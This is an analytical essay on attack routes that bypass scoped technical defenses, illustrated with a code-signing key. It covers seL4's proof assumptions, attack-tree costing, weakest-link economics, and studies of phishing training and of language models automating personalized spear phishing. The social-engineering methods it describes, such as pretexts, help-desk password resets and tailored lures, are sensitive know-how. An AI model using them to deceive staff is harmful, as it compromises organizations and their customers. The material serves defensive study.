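# Human, insider, supply-chain and physical attack routes outside a scoped technical defense

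## What a scoped technical defense covers and what it assumes

Computer security protects assets, such as data, machines and cryptographic keys, from people who would steal, alter or misuse them. A defender usually starts with a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what the attacker can do, and which attacks the defense has to stop. Many threat models list only technical methods, such as exploiting software flaws or breaking weak encryption. A defense based on such a list is called a scoped technical defense, and it is meant to protect named assets only against the listed methods.

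Attacks outside a scoped technical defense include lying to an employee, winning one over, paying or threatening one, tampering with a product before delivery, and walking into the building. A channel is a class of ways to reach an asset: software, deception, persuasion, insiders (people who misuse legitimate access), suppliers or physical access. A route is a particular path to the asset and may combine several channels, as when a phone call to an employee yields a password that opens a server. The attack surface here is every point at which an attacker can act on the system, including people, suppliers and buildings, though engineers often use the term only for software interfaces.

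The trusted computing base, a term from operating-system research, is the set of parts that must work for the rest to be secure. A part is "trusted" in this sense if the protection fails when it fails, whether or not it is reliable.

Von der Assen, Hochuli and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Danger Within* that threat modeling in practice often covers only the technical parts of a system. Their motivating case is the Swiss COVID-19 certificate system. A large public security test found over 100 vulnerabilities, which the project mitigated, but thousands of forged certificates still appeared. The forgers had used staff at private testing centers who were authorized to issue certificates. Background checks or a rule that two people must approve each certificate might have stopped this, but testing for software flaws doesn't cover such controls. This single case doesn't show how common the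 pattern is.

Adding a channel does not complete the list either. The same researchers built a tool that reads diagrams of business processes and flags insider threats. It flagged seven kinds of threat in the process insurance clerks use to issue a number and card, and the company's experts considered all seven relevant. The company's security expert then named three more that might apply, including social engineering (deceiving people into granting access).

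### A signing key in a data center

Suppose a company sends software releases to its customers' machines and signs each one with a private key that it keeps in a data center. The machines use the matching public key to check that a release came from the company and that nobody altered it on the way. Anyone who controls the private key can therefore get any code accepted on all those machines. The defender's job is to stop people from stealing or misusing the key.

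A signing key can be misused without being stolen. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency, lists theft and misuse as separate threats. A thief who takes the key can sign anything, and some systems have only limited means of revoking it afterwards. In the other case, the key stays in place and the legitimate signing system signs the wrong file because of a mistake, poor governance, an insider or an intrusion. The harm to a customer who installs a malicious update is much the same either way.

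The same white paper covers most of what a purely technical defender would do. The defender would keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that produces signatures on request without releasing the key. DigiCert's *What Are Code Signing Best Practices?* notes that certified hardware has been compulsory for publicly trusted certificates since June 2023. The defender would also isolate the signing system from the production network, use a well-tested cryptographic library, and give developers a separate system for test builds, with keys that do not chain back to the same root. Finally, the defender would require more than a password at login, log every use of the key, and store the logs where an intruder cannot overwrite them.

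Cooper and colleagues also recommend that different people administer the signing system and submit code to it, and that companies consider requiring two people to approve each signature. Software can enforce the second rule by requiring two sets of credentials, but it cannot verify that the people using them are honest, free from threats and correctly informed about what they are approving.

Now suppose the defender does all of this well. Several groups of people can still reach the key, or the machinery that uses it:

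- Administrators configure the signing system and decide which accounts may submit code.
- The help desk resets passwords and replaces lost login devices, so it can hand an administrator's access to a caller who sounds like that administrator.
- Suppliers make the security module, the servers and the build tools, and send out updates for them.
- Guards decide who gets into the room.

None of these routes requires an attacker to break any software, and the company cannot simply remove them. Without a help desk, for example, an administrator who loses a phone stays locked out.

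### What the seL4 proof covers

Technical defense may look inadequate only because ordinary software is full of holes, and a perfect defense might do better. The closest thing to a perfect one is probably seL4, a microkernel that researchers in Sydney wrote with formal proof in mind. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system. It has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so a single bug in it can do arbitrary damage. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code, backed by some 480,000 lines of machine-checked proofs and specifications.

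The base of the proof is functional correctness, which means the kernel does exactly what its specification describes. No program running on top of the kernel can subvert it with a malformed request or a buffer overflow. On some processors the proof also covers the binary code, so the compiler doesn't need to be trusted.

Further proofs establish that the specification enforces security properties. Take integrity, the property that no program changes data without permission. Permissions live in a policy *p*, a graph of which component holds which authority (read, write, send and so on) over which other component. Let *s* be the state of the machine before a kernel call and *s′* the state after it. Leaving out some side conditions, the theorem is:

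> If *s* conforms to *p*, then every difference between *s* and *s′* is a change that *p* permits the calling component to make.

A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that *s′* also conforms to *p*, so the same argument applies to every later call.

Confidentiality is harder to state, because reading leaves no visible mark. The proof compares two runs of the machine. Their starting states look identical to a component P, and also to the running component if the policy lets it pass information to P, but may differ everywhere else. After one step, the two resulting states must still look identical to P. If they always do, P cannot learn anything from the parts that differed.

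This would do a lot to protect the signing key. If the signing program is in one component and a network-facing program is in another, *p* can let the second send requests to the first but not write to its memory. An attacker who takes over the network-facing program and runs any code he likes there still cannot alter the signing program's private memory.

The guarantee rests on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out openly:

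- The hardware works as the model predicts and nobody has tampered with it. (Makers of secure processors often leave physical attacks out of their threat models too.)
- The hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm processors, is correct, and so is the management of the processor's caches.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, has loaded the kernel properly and left it in a consistent state.
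- No device writes directly to memory behind the processor's back, unless someone has separately verified its driver.
- For confidentiality only, the model contains every channel through which information can leak. The Foundation says outright that this is not the case. The proof excludes timing channels, in which a program infers a secret from how long something takes. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes work that builds on the existing proofs to deal with them.

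Klein and colleagues also assume that somebody has configured the system in accordance with the policy *p*. They built a tool that turns a written description of the system into a correctly initialized machine, and proved the tool's design correct. This leaves less room for error in carrying out the description, but a person still has to decide what the policy should be.

seL4's record gives some evidence of how much the assumptions matter. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code (hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code). The project is reporting on itself, but the source is public, and one would expect defects to turn up in the parts the proof did not cover.

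Suppose someone phones the administrator, claims to be a senior engineer, and says that an urgent fix has to go out tonight. The administrator approves the file and the system signs it. The kernel then receives a request from a component with the authority to make it. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the kernel checks that the rights are sufficient and performs the operation "with no further questions asked". *p* permits every change of state, so the theorem holds throughout the attack.

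The caller could instead talk the administrator into installing a new policy that lets the attacker's program write to the signing program's memory. The integrity theorem applies to that policy just as it did to the old one, so the kernel will enforce it correctly.

Klein and colleagues say that security proofs break when the logic is faulty, when the assumptions are unrealistic, or when the property proved does not mean what people thought it did. The case of the deceived administrator involves no faulty logic and need not violate any listed assumption. At most, it is a failure of the third kind, in which somebody took "integrity" to mean "the key is safe". The model does not represent who the caller is or whether his story is true, so no theorem about the model can depend on either. As the seL4 Foundation puts it, formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you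 mean". The Foundation also says that running seL4 does "not automatically" make a system secure, because security involves the whole system and the people in it.

The Foundation thinks further proofs could in theory eliminate its specific assumptions about assembly, boot code and hardware management, though some assumptions about the physical world would always remain. But nobody has a formal specification of an administrator, and it is hard to see what one would look like.

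### Two senses of "bounded"

The seL4 proof is bounded in two ways. Its scope is limited to software, which excludes the other channels. Its ambition is also limited, because the prover may stop once the proof is complete. The task of defending the signing key can be limited in either way without the other.

| | The defender may stop | The defender never stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Software only** | Prove the kernel correct, or fix every flaw on a fixed list | Hunt for flaws in the signing server for as long as the money lasts |
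| **Every channel** | Bring the yearly chance of losing the key, by any route, below 1% | Make the chance of losing the key as small as possible, at any cost |

A bounded goal is one that the defender can fully meet, after which further effort gains nothing. The left-hand column holds the bounded goals. The lower one is a case of satisficing, which means stopping once a result is good enough instead of looking for the best possible one. A defender with that goal has to consider guards and suppliers as well as code, but can stop once the goal is met. The defender at the top right has a narrow remit but can always gain something from more effort.

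The usual objection to a scoped defense is that the attacker will come in some other way. This objection concerns which attacks the defense should cover, so someone could accept it entirely and still want the defender to have a stopping point. A list of attack methods can be long and still finite, like the one the research institute RAND compiled for the theft of AI models.

A stopping point can also be temporary. The seL4 developers update their proofs every time they merge a change into the main version of the kernel, so finishing the proofs for one version still leaves some work for the next.

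### When a defense is sufficient

If a defender may stop when the defense is good enough, "good enough" needs a definition. Call a defense of asset *A* sufficient, for a time *T*, an attacker budget *B* and a tolerated probability *ε*, if

> Pr(loss of *A* within *T*, by any route, against an attacker who can spend *B*) ≤ *ε*.

"Loss" has to include misuse, or the defender of the signing key will have defined half the problem away.

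The word "secure" doesn't specify any of these. Without them, a claim that a system is secure can't be judged true or false, just as a claim that a bridge is strong enough can't be judged without knowing the load. The same data center might be sufficient at a tolerance of 1% against a criminal with $100,000 and one year, but far from sufficient against a government with $50 million and ten years. Time alone makes a large difference, since a 1% chance of loss each year comes to about 9.6% over a decade if the years are independent.

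Parts of the industry have long reasoned this way without writing down the formula. In its April 2026 post *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox maker Mozilla says it once considered reducing exploits to zero unrealistic. It aimed instead to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. That goal sets a value for *B* but leaves *T* and *ε* unspecified.

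The definition counts loss of the key "by any route", including routes that don't involve software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of losing the key through software is 0.1% and the chance of losing it in some other way is 5%. The total chance of loss is then between 5% and 5.1%. If attackers behaved as before, flawless software would reduce it by at most 0.1 percentage points. A scoped defense can be sufficient under this definition only if something other than the defense already keeps the chance of loss outside its scope below *ε*.

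One objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. Von der Assen and colleagues similarly argue that, for emerging risks, there may be no complete list of threats and their likelihoods to check a threat model against. So a claim of sufficiency is always an estimate, and possibly a bad one, but it at least commits the person making it to something that could turn out false.

### Why the question arises for AI

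Finding and patching software flaws looks like a good job for an AI system because the task is narrow, people can check the results, and it seems to have an end. Firefox 150 shipped with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's optimistic post concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now hope to find them all.

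If that is right, the task is limited in both scope and ambition, which is much of its appeal. Mozilla cautions that as AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and bugs could then multiply as fast as the tools find them. Even if that doesn't happen, the finite set covers only defects in a browser, and not other attack routes such as the help desk at the company that holds the signing key.

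The attacker may also have a capable AI, with no such limits on its task. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that the same model could carry out multi-stage network attacks autonomously.

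## The argument that attackers will take the cheapest open route

Written out in full, the objection that an attacker will simply go around a scoped technical defense has four premises:

1. A scoped defense leaves some channels uncovered.
2. At least one of those channels leads to the same asset at a cost the attacker can bear.
3. The attacker finds that channel and uses it.
4. The defender cannot cover the missing channels and keep a bounded goal.

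Premise 1 is true by definition. If premises 2 and 3 also hold, and the attacker's chance of success is above the tolerated *ε*, then this defense is insufficient. That conclusion applies only to this defense and this attacker. If the company retrained its help desk, the combined defense might be good enough.

Premises 1 to 3 don't establish the stronger conclusion that no bounded defense can ever be sufficient. Only premise 4 does, because it rules out the obvious remedy of adding the missing channels to the list and stopping once they are covered. Stories about break-ins do little to support premise 4. A thousand cases of deceived help-desk staff would be good evidence for premises 2 and 3, but they wouldn't show that a company can't fix its help desk and then stop adding defenses.

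### Pricing the routes

Premise 2 is a claim about costs, and Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) gives a simple way to calculate them. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top of a tree, lists the ways of reaching it underneath, and breaks each of those down in the same way until every branch ends in an action that someone can price.

His example is a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for a faulty installation. These are alternatives, so the thief pays only for the cheapest. Some branches instead consist of steps that are all necessary. To overhear the combination, the thief has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the numbers aloud, so he pays for both. The two rules are:

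> Cost of a set of alternatives = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)
>
> Cost of a set of required steps = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

Using invented prices for the company with the signing key, suppose that breaking the signing software costs the attacker $1 million, deceiving the help desk $50,000, bribing an administrator $500,000, corrupting a supplier $2 million, and breaking into the data center $5 million. The company then hardens its software, which raises the price of the software route to $10 million. The help desk and administrator routes each count as "fixed" when they cost more than $2 million.

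| What the company has fixed | Cheapest route left | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Help desk | $50,000 |
| Software | Help desk | $50,000 |
| Help desk | Bribe | $500,000 |
| Help desk and software | Bribe | $500,000 |
| Help desk and bribery | Software | $1 million |
| Help desk, bribery and software | Supplier | $2 million |

The cost of the cheapest attack stays the same until the company fixes the help desk. The tenfold improvement in software makes no difference until the company has also dealt with bribery, and even then it only doubles that cost, because the supplier becomes the cheapest route.

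The next-cheapest route also limits how much non-technical measures can raise the cost of an attack. In one of Schneier's examples, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Paying that person a higher salary might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of the attack would rise only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten him instead.

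Each additional step that a route requires raises the attacker's cost. If two administrators have to approve each signature, the attacker needs two bribes, which raises the cost of that route from $500,000 to $1 million. The cost of the help-desk route also doubles, to $100,000, because the caller has to obtain two logins. That assumes the second call is as hard as the first, but it may be easier if the caller has learned what the staff ask.

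Schneier also applied the method to PGP, a program for encrypting email. His tree showed that recording the victim's keystrokes or tampering with the program on the victim's disk was much easier than breaking either a 1024-bit or a 2048-bit key. The choice between the two key lengths, which users worried about at the time, therefore hardly mattered.

An attack tree also shows which routes a particular attacker can afford. A criminal with $100,000 can afford only the help desk route. Once the company has fixed that, he still can't afford the $1 million attack on the original software, so hardening the software was unnecessary against him. Schneier points out that attackers also differ in what they are willing to do. Organized criminals will risk prison, while a graduate student testing a system for fun probably won't bribe anyone.

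The calculation covers only the routes somebody thought of. Adding a forgotten route can lower the minimum but never raise it, so if the prices are right, the result is an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack. Schneier accepts that analysts will miss attacks. He suggests giving the attack tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary.

### The chance that some route works

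The cost calculation treats an attack as certain to work once the attacker has paid for it. Sufficiency is about probability, though, so it needs a different sum. If the attacker tries every route, the attempts are independent, and route *i* works with probability *p*ᵢ, then

> Pr(loss) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of each route working over some period is 0.20 for software, 0.10 for the help desk, 0.05 for bribery, 0.04 for a supplier and 0.02 for a break-in. The chance that none of them works is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98, or about 0.644, so the chance of losing the key is about 0.356. If the software were perfect, the 0.80 would become 1 and the chance of loss would fall to about 0.196.

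If the company tolerates a 1% chance of loss, 0.196 is nearly twenty times too high. Still, perfect software removed 45% of the risk here, whereas hardening the software achieved nothing at first in the cost calculation. The results differ because the cost calculation assumes an attacker who knows the cost of every route and always takes the cheapest, so securing any other route is wasted effort. The second calculation assumes that attempts arrive on every route regardless of what the defender does, so closing any route helps. Real attackers are probably somewhere in between, and the value of a scoped defense depends heavily on how readily they switch routes.

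The attempts may not be independent either. A badly run company is likely to have both careless programmers and a careless help desk, so the routes would tend to succeed or fail together. If their successes overlap as much as possible, the total chance of loss equals the largest single probability, which is 0.20 before the software is perfect and 0.10 afterwards. If no two routes ever work at once, the probabilities add up to 0.41 before and 0.21 after. Whatever the correlation, perfect software leaves at least a 10% chance of losing the key, so this defense is insufficient at a tolerance of 1%.

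An adaptive attacker causes more trouble because the probabilities then change in response to the defense. If the attacker gives up on the perfect software and uses the time for a second, independent attempt on the help desk, the chance that at least one of the two attempts works is 1 − 0.90², or 0.19. The total chance of loss is then about 0.276 instead of 0.196, which removes half of the benefit of perfect software. Adaptation can also help the defender, because a clumsy call to the help desk may put the staff on guard and make the next attempt harder.

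### Weakest-link economics

Economists have studied the same structure with more attention to who puts in the effort to defend the system. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) models a system's reliability as depending on the efforts of several people. In the weakest-link case, reliability equals the lowest effort anyone makes, so nobody gains by working harder than the least careful participant. If efforts add up instead, the main problem is free riding, where each person leaves the work to the others.

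The weakest-link case fits a company that hires a contractor to run its help desk. If the key is lost, the company may lose its customers, but the contractor loses only one contract, so it will take less care than the company would. The company would do better to pay the contractor for stricter checks on callers, because spending more on software doesn't solve this problem.

In the pattern that Böhme and Moore (2010) call the iterated weakest link, attackers exploit the weakest link, defenders fix it, attackers find the next one, and the cycle repeats. This fits the history of British payment card fraud, which moved abroad and online after banks introduced PINs.

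In the model, a defender owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000 and each one after that to cost $1,000 more than the last. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The attacker knows the true costs and, in every round, carries out the cheapest attack that the defender hasn't blocked, if it is profitable. The defender can only estimate the costs, and the parameter *σ* measures how far off those estimates may be.

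When the estimates are exact (*σ* = 0), the best plan is to block 11 attacks and leave 14 open. No attacks take place, because the open ones cost $26,000 or more and aren't worth it to the attacker. So a defense that covers fewer than half of the routes can protect the asset if the defender picks the right ones. Premises 1 and 3 could be true of this defender in general, but premise 2 is false.

Uncertainty makes it sensible to delay some defenses. At *σ* = 1, a defender who must choose every defense at the start blocks 12 attacks and suffers an attack in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who can add defenses later blocks only 9 at first and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but earns a better return on the security budget (52.8% against 31.2%) by learning from the attacks where to spend it. At *σ* = 4, the defender who must choose at the start does best by blocking nothing, while the one who can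 wait starts with 7 defenses and suffers attacks in 15.7% of rounds.

In the model, protecting the software first and fixing other weaknesses after attackers use them pays off because each attack costs the defender little. A loss of $25,000 is 2.5% of the asset's value. Even at *σ* = 4, attacks cost an average of about $3,900 a round, while the asset earns $50,000. The defender can absorb these losses and use what it learns in the next round. The result therefore doesn't justify starting with a software-only defense when an attack could cause a loss the defender can't recover from.

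The reasoning fails when the first loss is irreversible. A stolen signing key can be hard to revoke, so a thief may be able to keep signing malicious updates long after the company learns how he got it. The company then has no later round in which to use what it has learned, so it has to choose its defenses in advance, like the defender with one chance. The advice to block nothing when very uncertain probably doesn't carry over, though, because it comes from a model in which the loss is only $25,000.

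A defender in this position needs a cheaper source of information than a real theft. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work done before a system goes live, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and also raises the attacker's costs. For the signing key, an equivalent would be paying testers to phone the help desk and try to get an administrator's password reset.

Böhme and Moore add that their model counts only the defender's own losses. This matters a good deal for a signing key, because much of the harm from a malicious update falls on the customers who install it. A company could be right to wait, judged by its own losses, and still expose others to a risk they would not have accepted.

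### Does the attacker need to succeed only once?

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The first list includes the familiar security slogan that the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. The second includes the claim that attackers must penetrate all defenses. Both can be true, because an attacker needs only one successful campaign, but a campaign usually has many steps and all of them have to work. If only the slogan were true, premise 3 would follow almost automatically, because an attacker who kept trying would eventually get in.

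Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, divide an intrusion into seven stages. The attacker researches the target, builds a malicious file, delivers it, gets it to run, installs a back door, connects to it from outside, and steals or damages something. They argue that a defender who blocks any one stage defeats the attempt. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, similarly argues that a single sign of the intruder is enough for the defender to start responding, and that the further an intrusion spreads, the more likely someone is to notice it.

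If the defender has an independent chance *d* of noticing each step, the attacker's chance of staying unseen for *n* steps is

> Pr(unseen) = (1 − *d*)ⁿ

With seven steps and a 10% chance of detection at each, the attacker goes undetected 48% of the time. At 20% per step, this falls to 21%. The slogan is wrong about a single attempt, because the defender needs only one detection in seven steps to catch the attacker.

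Repetition can reverse the result. An attacker with a 21% chance per attempt has a 69% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. This assumes that failures cost the attacker little and teach the defender nothing, and Hutchins and colleagues deny both. Attackers reuse tools and servers to save money, so each failure gives the defender something to recognize next time. In the paper's example, the defenders block an attack in December and discover a new exploit in the process. In March the attacker gets past the earlier defenses by changing the packaging and delivery method, but reuses the exploit and fails again. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such attackers have "no inherent advantage". But the example only illustrates how the method should work and doesn't measure how often it does. Their argument also depends on defenders adapting faster than attackers.

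Lohn takes a middle position, arguing that a failed attempt does the attacker little harm unless it reveals his methods or infrastructure. He also expects AI to increase the number of attempts, which would force defenders to stop a larger share of them just to keep the rate of intrusions constant. For example, to keep the total chance of loss at 1% over 100 independent attempts, defenders would have to keep the chance per attempt to about 0.01%. More attempts would also give defenders more opportunities to trace the attacker.

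Lohn gives a thought experiment in which a strong defensive AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, while a weaker attacking AI finds only a thousand. The attacker wins if the defender missed even one of the thousand. If the defender has an independent 99.9% chance of finding each one, the attacker has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. But Lohn notes that the stronger system might instead find everything the weaker one finds and more, leaving the attacker with nothing. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the two systems search in similar ways. On either assumption, a defensive AI that looks only for software flaws will miss weaknesses at the help desk.

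The detection reply is much weaker for routes like that one. The seven stages describe an attack with malicious software, which gives the defender many chances to notice something. A caller who wants an administrator's login may need only two steps, the phone call and the login. If nobody monitors the calls, the first step has almost no chance of being detected, and the login looks like the administrator's own. If the login has a 20% chance of being detected, the attacker stays unseen 80% of the time, compared with 21% for the seven-step intrusion. Bejtlich concedes that detection depends on how much the defenders can see, which is often outside the security team's control.

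A scoped defense can still help against attackers who arrive through other channels. As long as the key stays inside its hardware module, every misuse of it requires a request to the signing system. The company can compare the log of signatures with its list of intended releases and find the false one, whether the cause was a software flaw, a bribe or a phone call, though an insider who can edit the list could defeat this check. The comparison only prevents a loss if it happens before customers install the update. Lohn suggests delaying dangerous operations until a person has approved them, and a compulsory wait between signing and release would serve the same purpose, but it would also delay urgent security fixes.

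### The condition for sufficiency

Premise 2 fails if the open routes are too expensive for the attacker, and premise 3 can fail if someone notices the attacker in time. A scoped defense can therefore be sufficient only if, for every route it leaves uncovered, either the attacker can't afford the route or someone else stops attacks on it often enough to keep the total chance of loss within *ε*.

The help desk is the only uncovered route the company has to worry about against the criminal with $100,000. The software team can leave that to whoever manages the help desk, provided that person fixes it. A government with $50 million can afford all four uncovered routes. Even if the software is perfect, the company also needs people to vet administrators, check suppliers and guard the building well enough to stop that government.

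## Social engineering: deceiving people who hold legitimate access

The criminal with $100,000 could afford only one route to the signing key, a phone call to the help desk. That call is social engineering, which means getting a person to grant access or take an action by deceiving them about who is asking or why. In the most familiar form, phishing, the attacker sends a message under a false identity, usually with a link to click. Spear phishing is phishing written for one particular recipient, and vishing is phishing by phone.

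Social engineering can exploit what its target already wants to do. A help-desk agent wants to help an engineer who has lost his phone, so a caller only has to convince the agent that he is that engineer. Social engineering relies on deception, whereas persuasion can change what a person believes or is willing to do without any lies. A deceived employee also differs from an insider, who knows that he is misusing his access. If someone revealed the caller's true identity halfway through the call, the deceived employee would hang up, while an insider would carry on. Vetting and good pay help against insiders but do little against social engineering, because a caller can deceive a loyal employee too.

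### The stages of a deception

The attacker usually begins with research. Company websites, staff directories and social media list employees' names, job titles and colleagues. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) searched for public information about the 7,741 employees of a German university and found some for 4,010 (52%).

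The attacker then needs a pretext, which *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) defines as the scenario, role or request that makes a message look legitimate. The request is often small and routine, such as opening a document or resetting a login. Some attackers set up the pretext through a different medium first. Masaryk University's *Vishing* describes scams in which a fake text or email warns of some danger, and someone posing as a bank employee then phones, offering to help.

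Finally, the attacker signs in as the employee and uses their access. A scoped technical defense has little chance of detecting the attack until this point.

### Trials of phishing training

Companies usually respond to phishing by training their staff. Many require an annual course, and many also send simulated phishing emails. An employee who clicks a link in one lands on a page that explains the mistake, a method the industry calls embedded training.

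*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of embedded training at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The trial ran for eight months of 2023 and covered 19,789 employees, whom the hospital assigned at random to five groups of about 3,950. Every employee received one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten lures whose order varied within each group. A click on the link counted as a failure. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups got either generic advice or advice about the exact email they had fallen for, presented as either a static page or an interactive exercise.

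On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of lure made far more difference:

| Lure | Control group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrollment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
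| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training did help with the login lure, where it cut failures by around two thirds. But an attacker can simply write about vacations instead.

By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked on at least one lure, and hundreds who had avoided the first seven fell for the eighth. This limits embedded training, which reaches only the people who click. In a typical campaign that was about 10% of staff, and most of those people ignored it. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them.

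Employees who completed an interactive training session had 19% lower odds of failing later than employees who received one and didn't finish. This doesn't establish that the hospital should have made people finish the training, because those who finished may just have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because employees who completed a static page showed no such advantage. Each additional static session completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing, although only people who clicked repeatedly had the chance to complete several.

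The researchers also found no relation between how recently employees had taken the annual course and how often they failed. This is weaker evidence against the course because the hospital required everyone to take it, leaving no untrained group for comparison.

The trial is a limited guide to real attacks because the hospital set its email filters to let the lures through, and the researchers counted clicks rather than stolen passwords. In a real attack, the filters would block some emails, and some people who clicked would not enter their passwords. But a real attacker could also send the vacation lure to everyone every time.

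### Why a 10% failure rate is enough

The formula for an attacker who tries several routes also applies to one who sends the same email to many people. If each of *n* recipients independently has a chance *p* of falling for it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At *p* = 10%, ten emails give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one failure, 44 emails give 99%, and 100 emails give 99.997%. Training with the average effect seen in the hospital trial would reduce *p* to 8.3%, and the attacker would then need 54 emails instead of 44 to reach 99%. Even with the weakest lure, which caught 1.8% of its recipients overall, the attacker would need only 251, so an organization with thousands of employees can't rely on nobody clicking.

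However, taking over one employee's account does not give an attacker the signing key. Suppose only five administrators can reach the signing system and each has a 10% chance of giving up a login. The attacker then has a 41% chance of getting at least one login. Training would reduce this to 35%. Requiring two administrators to approve each signature would reduce the attacker's chance of success to 8%, because the attacker would need two of the five logins. That is still well above a tolerance of 1%, and it is optimistic, since a pretext that fools one administrator will probably work on a colleague. But changing administrators' permissions reduces the risk much more here than training them to be more alert.

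### Employees as sensors

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) reports a 15-month experiment at a company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT. During their normal work, 14,773 employees received simulated phishing emails. The researchers measured clicks and dangerous actions, such as typing in a password or enabling macros in an attachment. Voluntary embedded training made employees more susceptible to phishing. The researchers suggest that it may have given people a false sense that the IT department was protecting them.

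Short warnings at the top of suspicious emails helped, and longer explanations of what looked wrong added nothing significant. A button for reporting suspicious emails also helped. Employees reported thousands of emails, including some from hundreds of real campaigns that nobody had seen before. Lain and colleagues conclude from how quickly employees reported the simulated emails that a company could detect a new campaign within a few minutes of its launch. Reporting rates stayed high enough for this throughout the experiment, and a mixture of automatic and manual checks kept the workload manageable.

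Sending a deceptive email to more people raises the chance that someone reports it, just as it raises the chance that someone falls for it. If each recipient has a 5% chance of reporting the email (an invented figure), a campaign sent to 100 people has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one report. The company can then delete the remaining copies and reset the passwords of anyone who clicked, but this may be too late because some attackers will need only minutes.

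A small, targeted attack will probably go unreported. At the same 5% reporting rate, an attacker who emails three administrators has only a 14% chance of being reported. Phone calls are worse for the defender, because the report button in a mail program doesn't cover them and an agent who believed the caller has no reason to report anything.

### AI-written lures

Until recently, an attacker had to choose between sending a generic email to many people and a tailored email to a few. Language models can research each target and write each one a separate email.

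*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding et al., 2024) describes an early test of four kinds of email on 101 people. Only 12% of recipients clicked in generic control emails, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human help. With around 25 people in each group, each of the higher figures could easily be off by 20 points, so the experiment showed that AI personalization works but not that it matches an expert's.

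Czybik and colleagues tested a much larger group and got a different ranking. They ran their experiment as part of the German university's routine phishing exercises. Open models running on the researchers' own machines turned web search results into a short profile of each target, then wrote an email tailored to that profile.

| Type of email | Emails sent | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 4.1% |
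| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalized by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalized by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0% is a share of emails sent. The other rates are shares of emails delivered.)

The effect of personalization on the click rate is probably smaller than the near tripling the researchers report, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have public information, and their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% by subgroup. Every employee had been warned about the exercise a week before it began, which would lower click rates, and the university again let the emails past its spam filter, which would raise them.

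Employees with the most public information about them clicked on AI-personalized emails significantly less than those with little or a moderate amount, who clicked on about 12%. The models reused slightly less of a long profile than of a short one, so having more information didn't make the emails more visibly personal. Well-known people may also be warier.

The human-written emails were more than twice as effective as the AI emails, but a senior researcher who knows phishing well spent seven minutes on each one. An AI email cost about $0.03. At the measured click rates, each click cost about $0.30 with AI and took about 29 minutes of the expert's time without it. To match the AI's cost per click, the expert would have to work for about $0.62 an hour.

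So AI helps an attacker most when there are thousands of targets. For the five administrators who can reach the signing key, he would do better to write the emails himself. If the university's click rates applied, 35 minutes of work would give him a 75% chance of at least one click, compared with 41% for the AI emails. This could change quickly, because Czybik and colleagues used fairly modest open models and deliberately avoided tuning the attack, and they regard their result as a lower bound.

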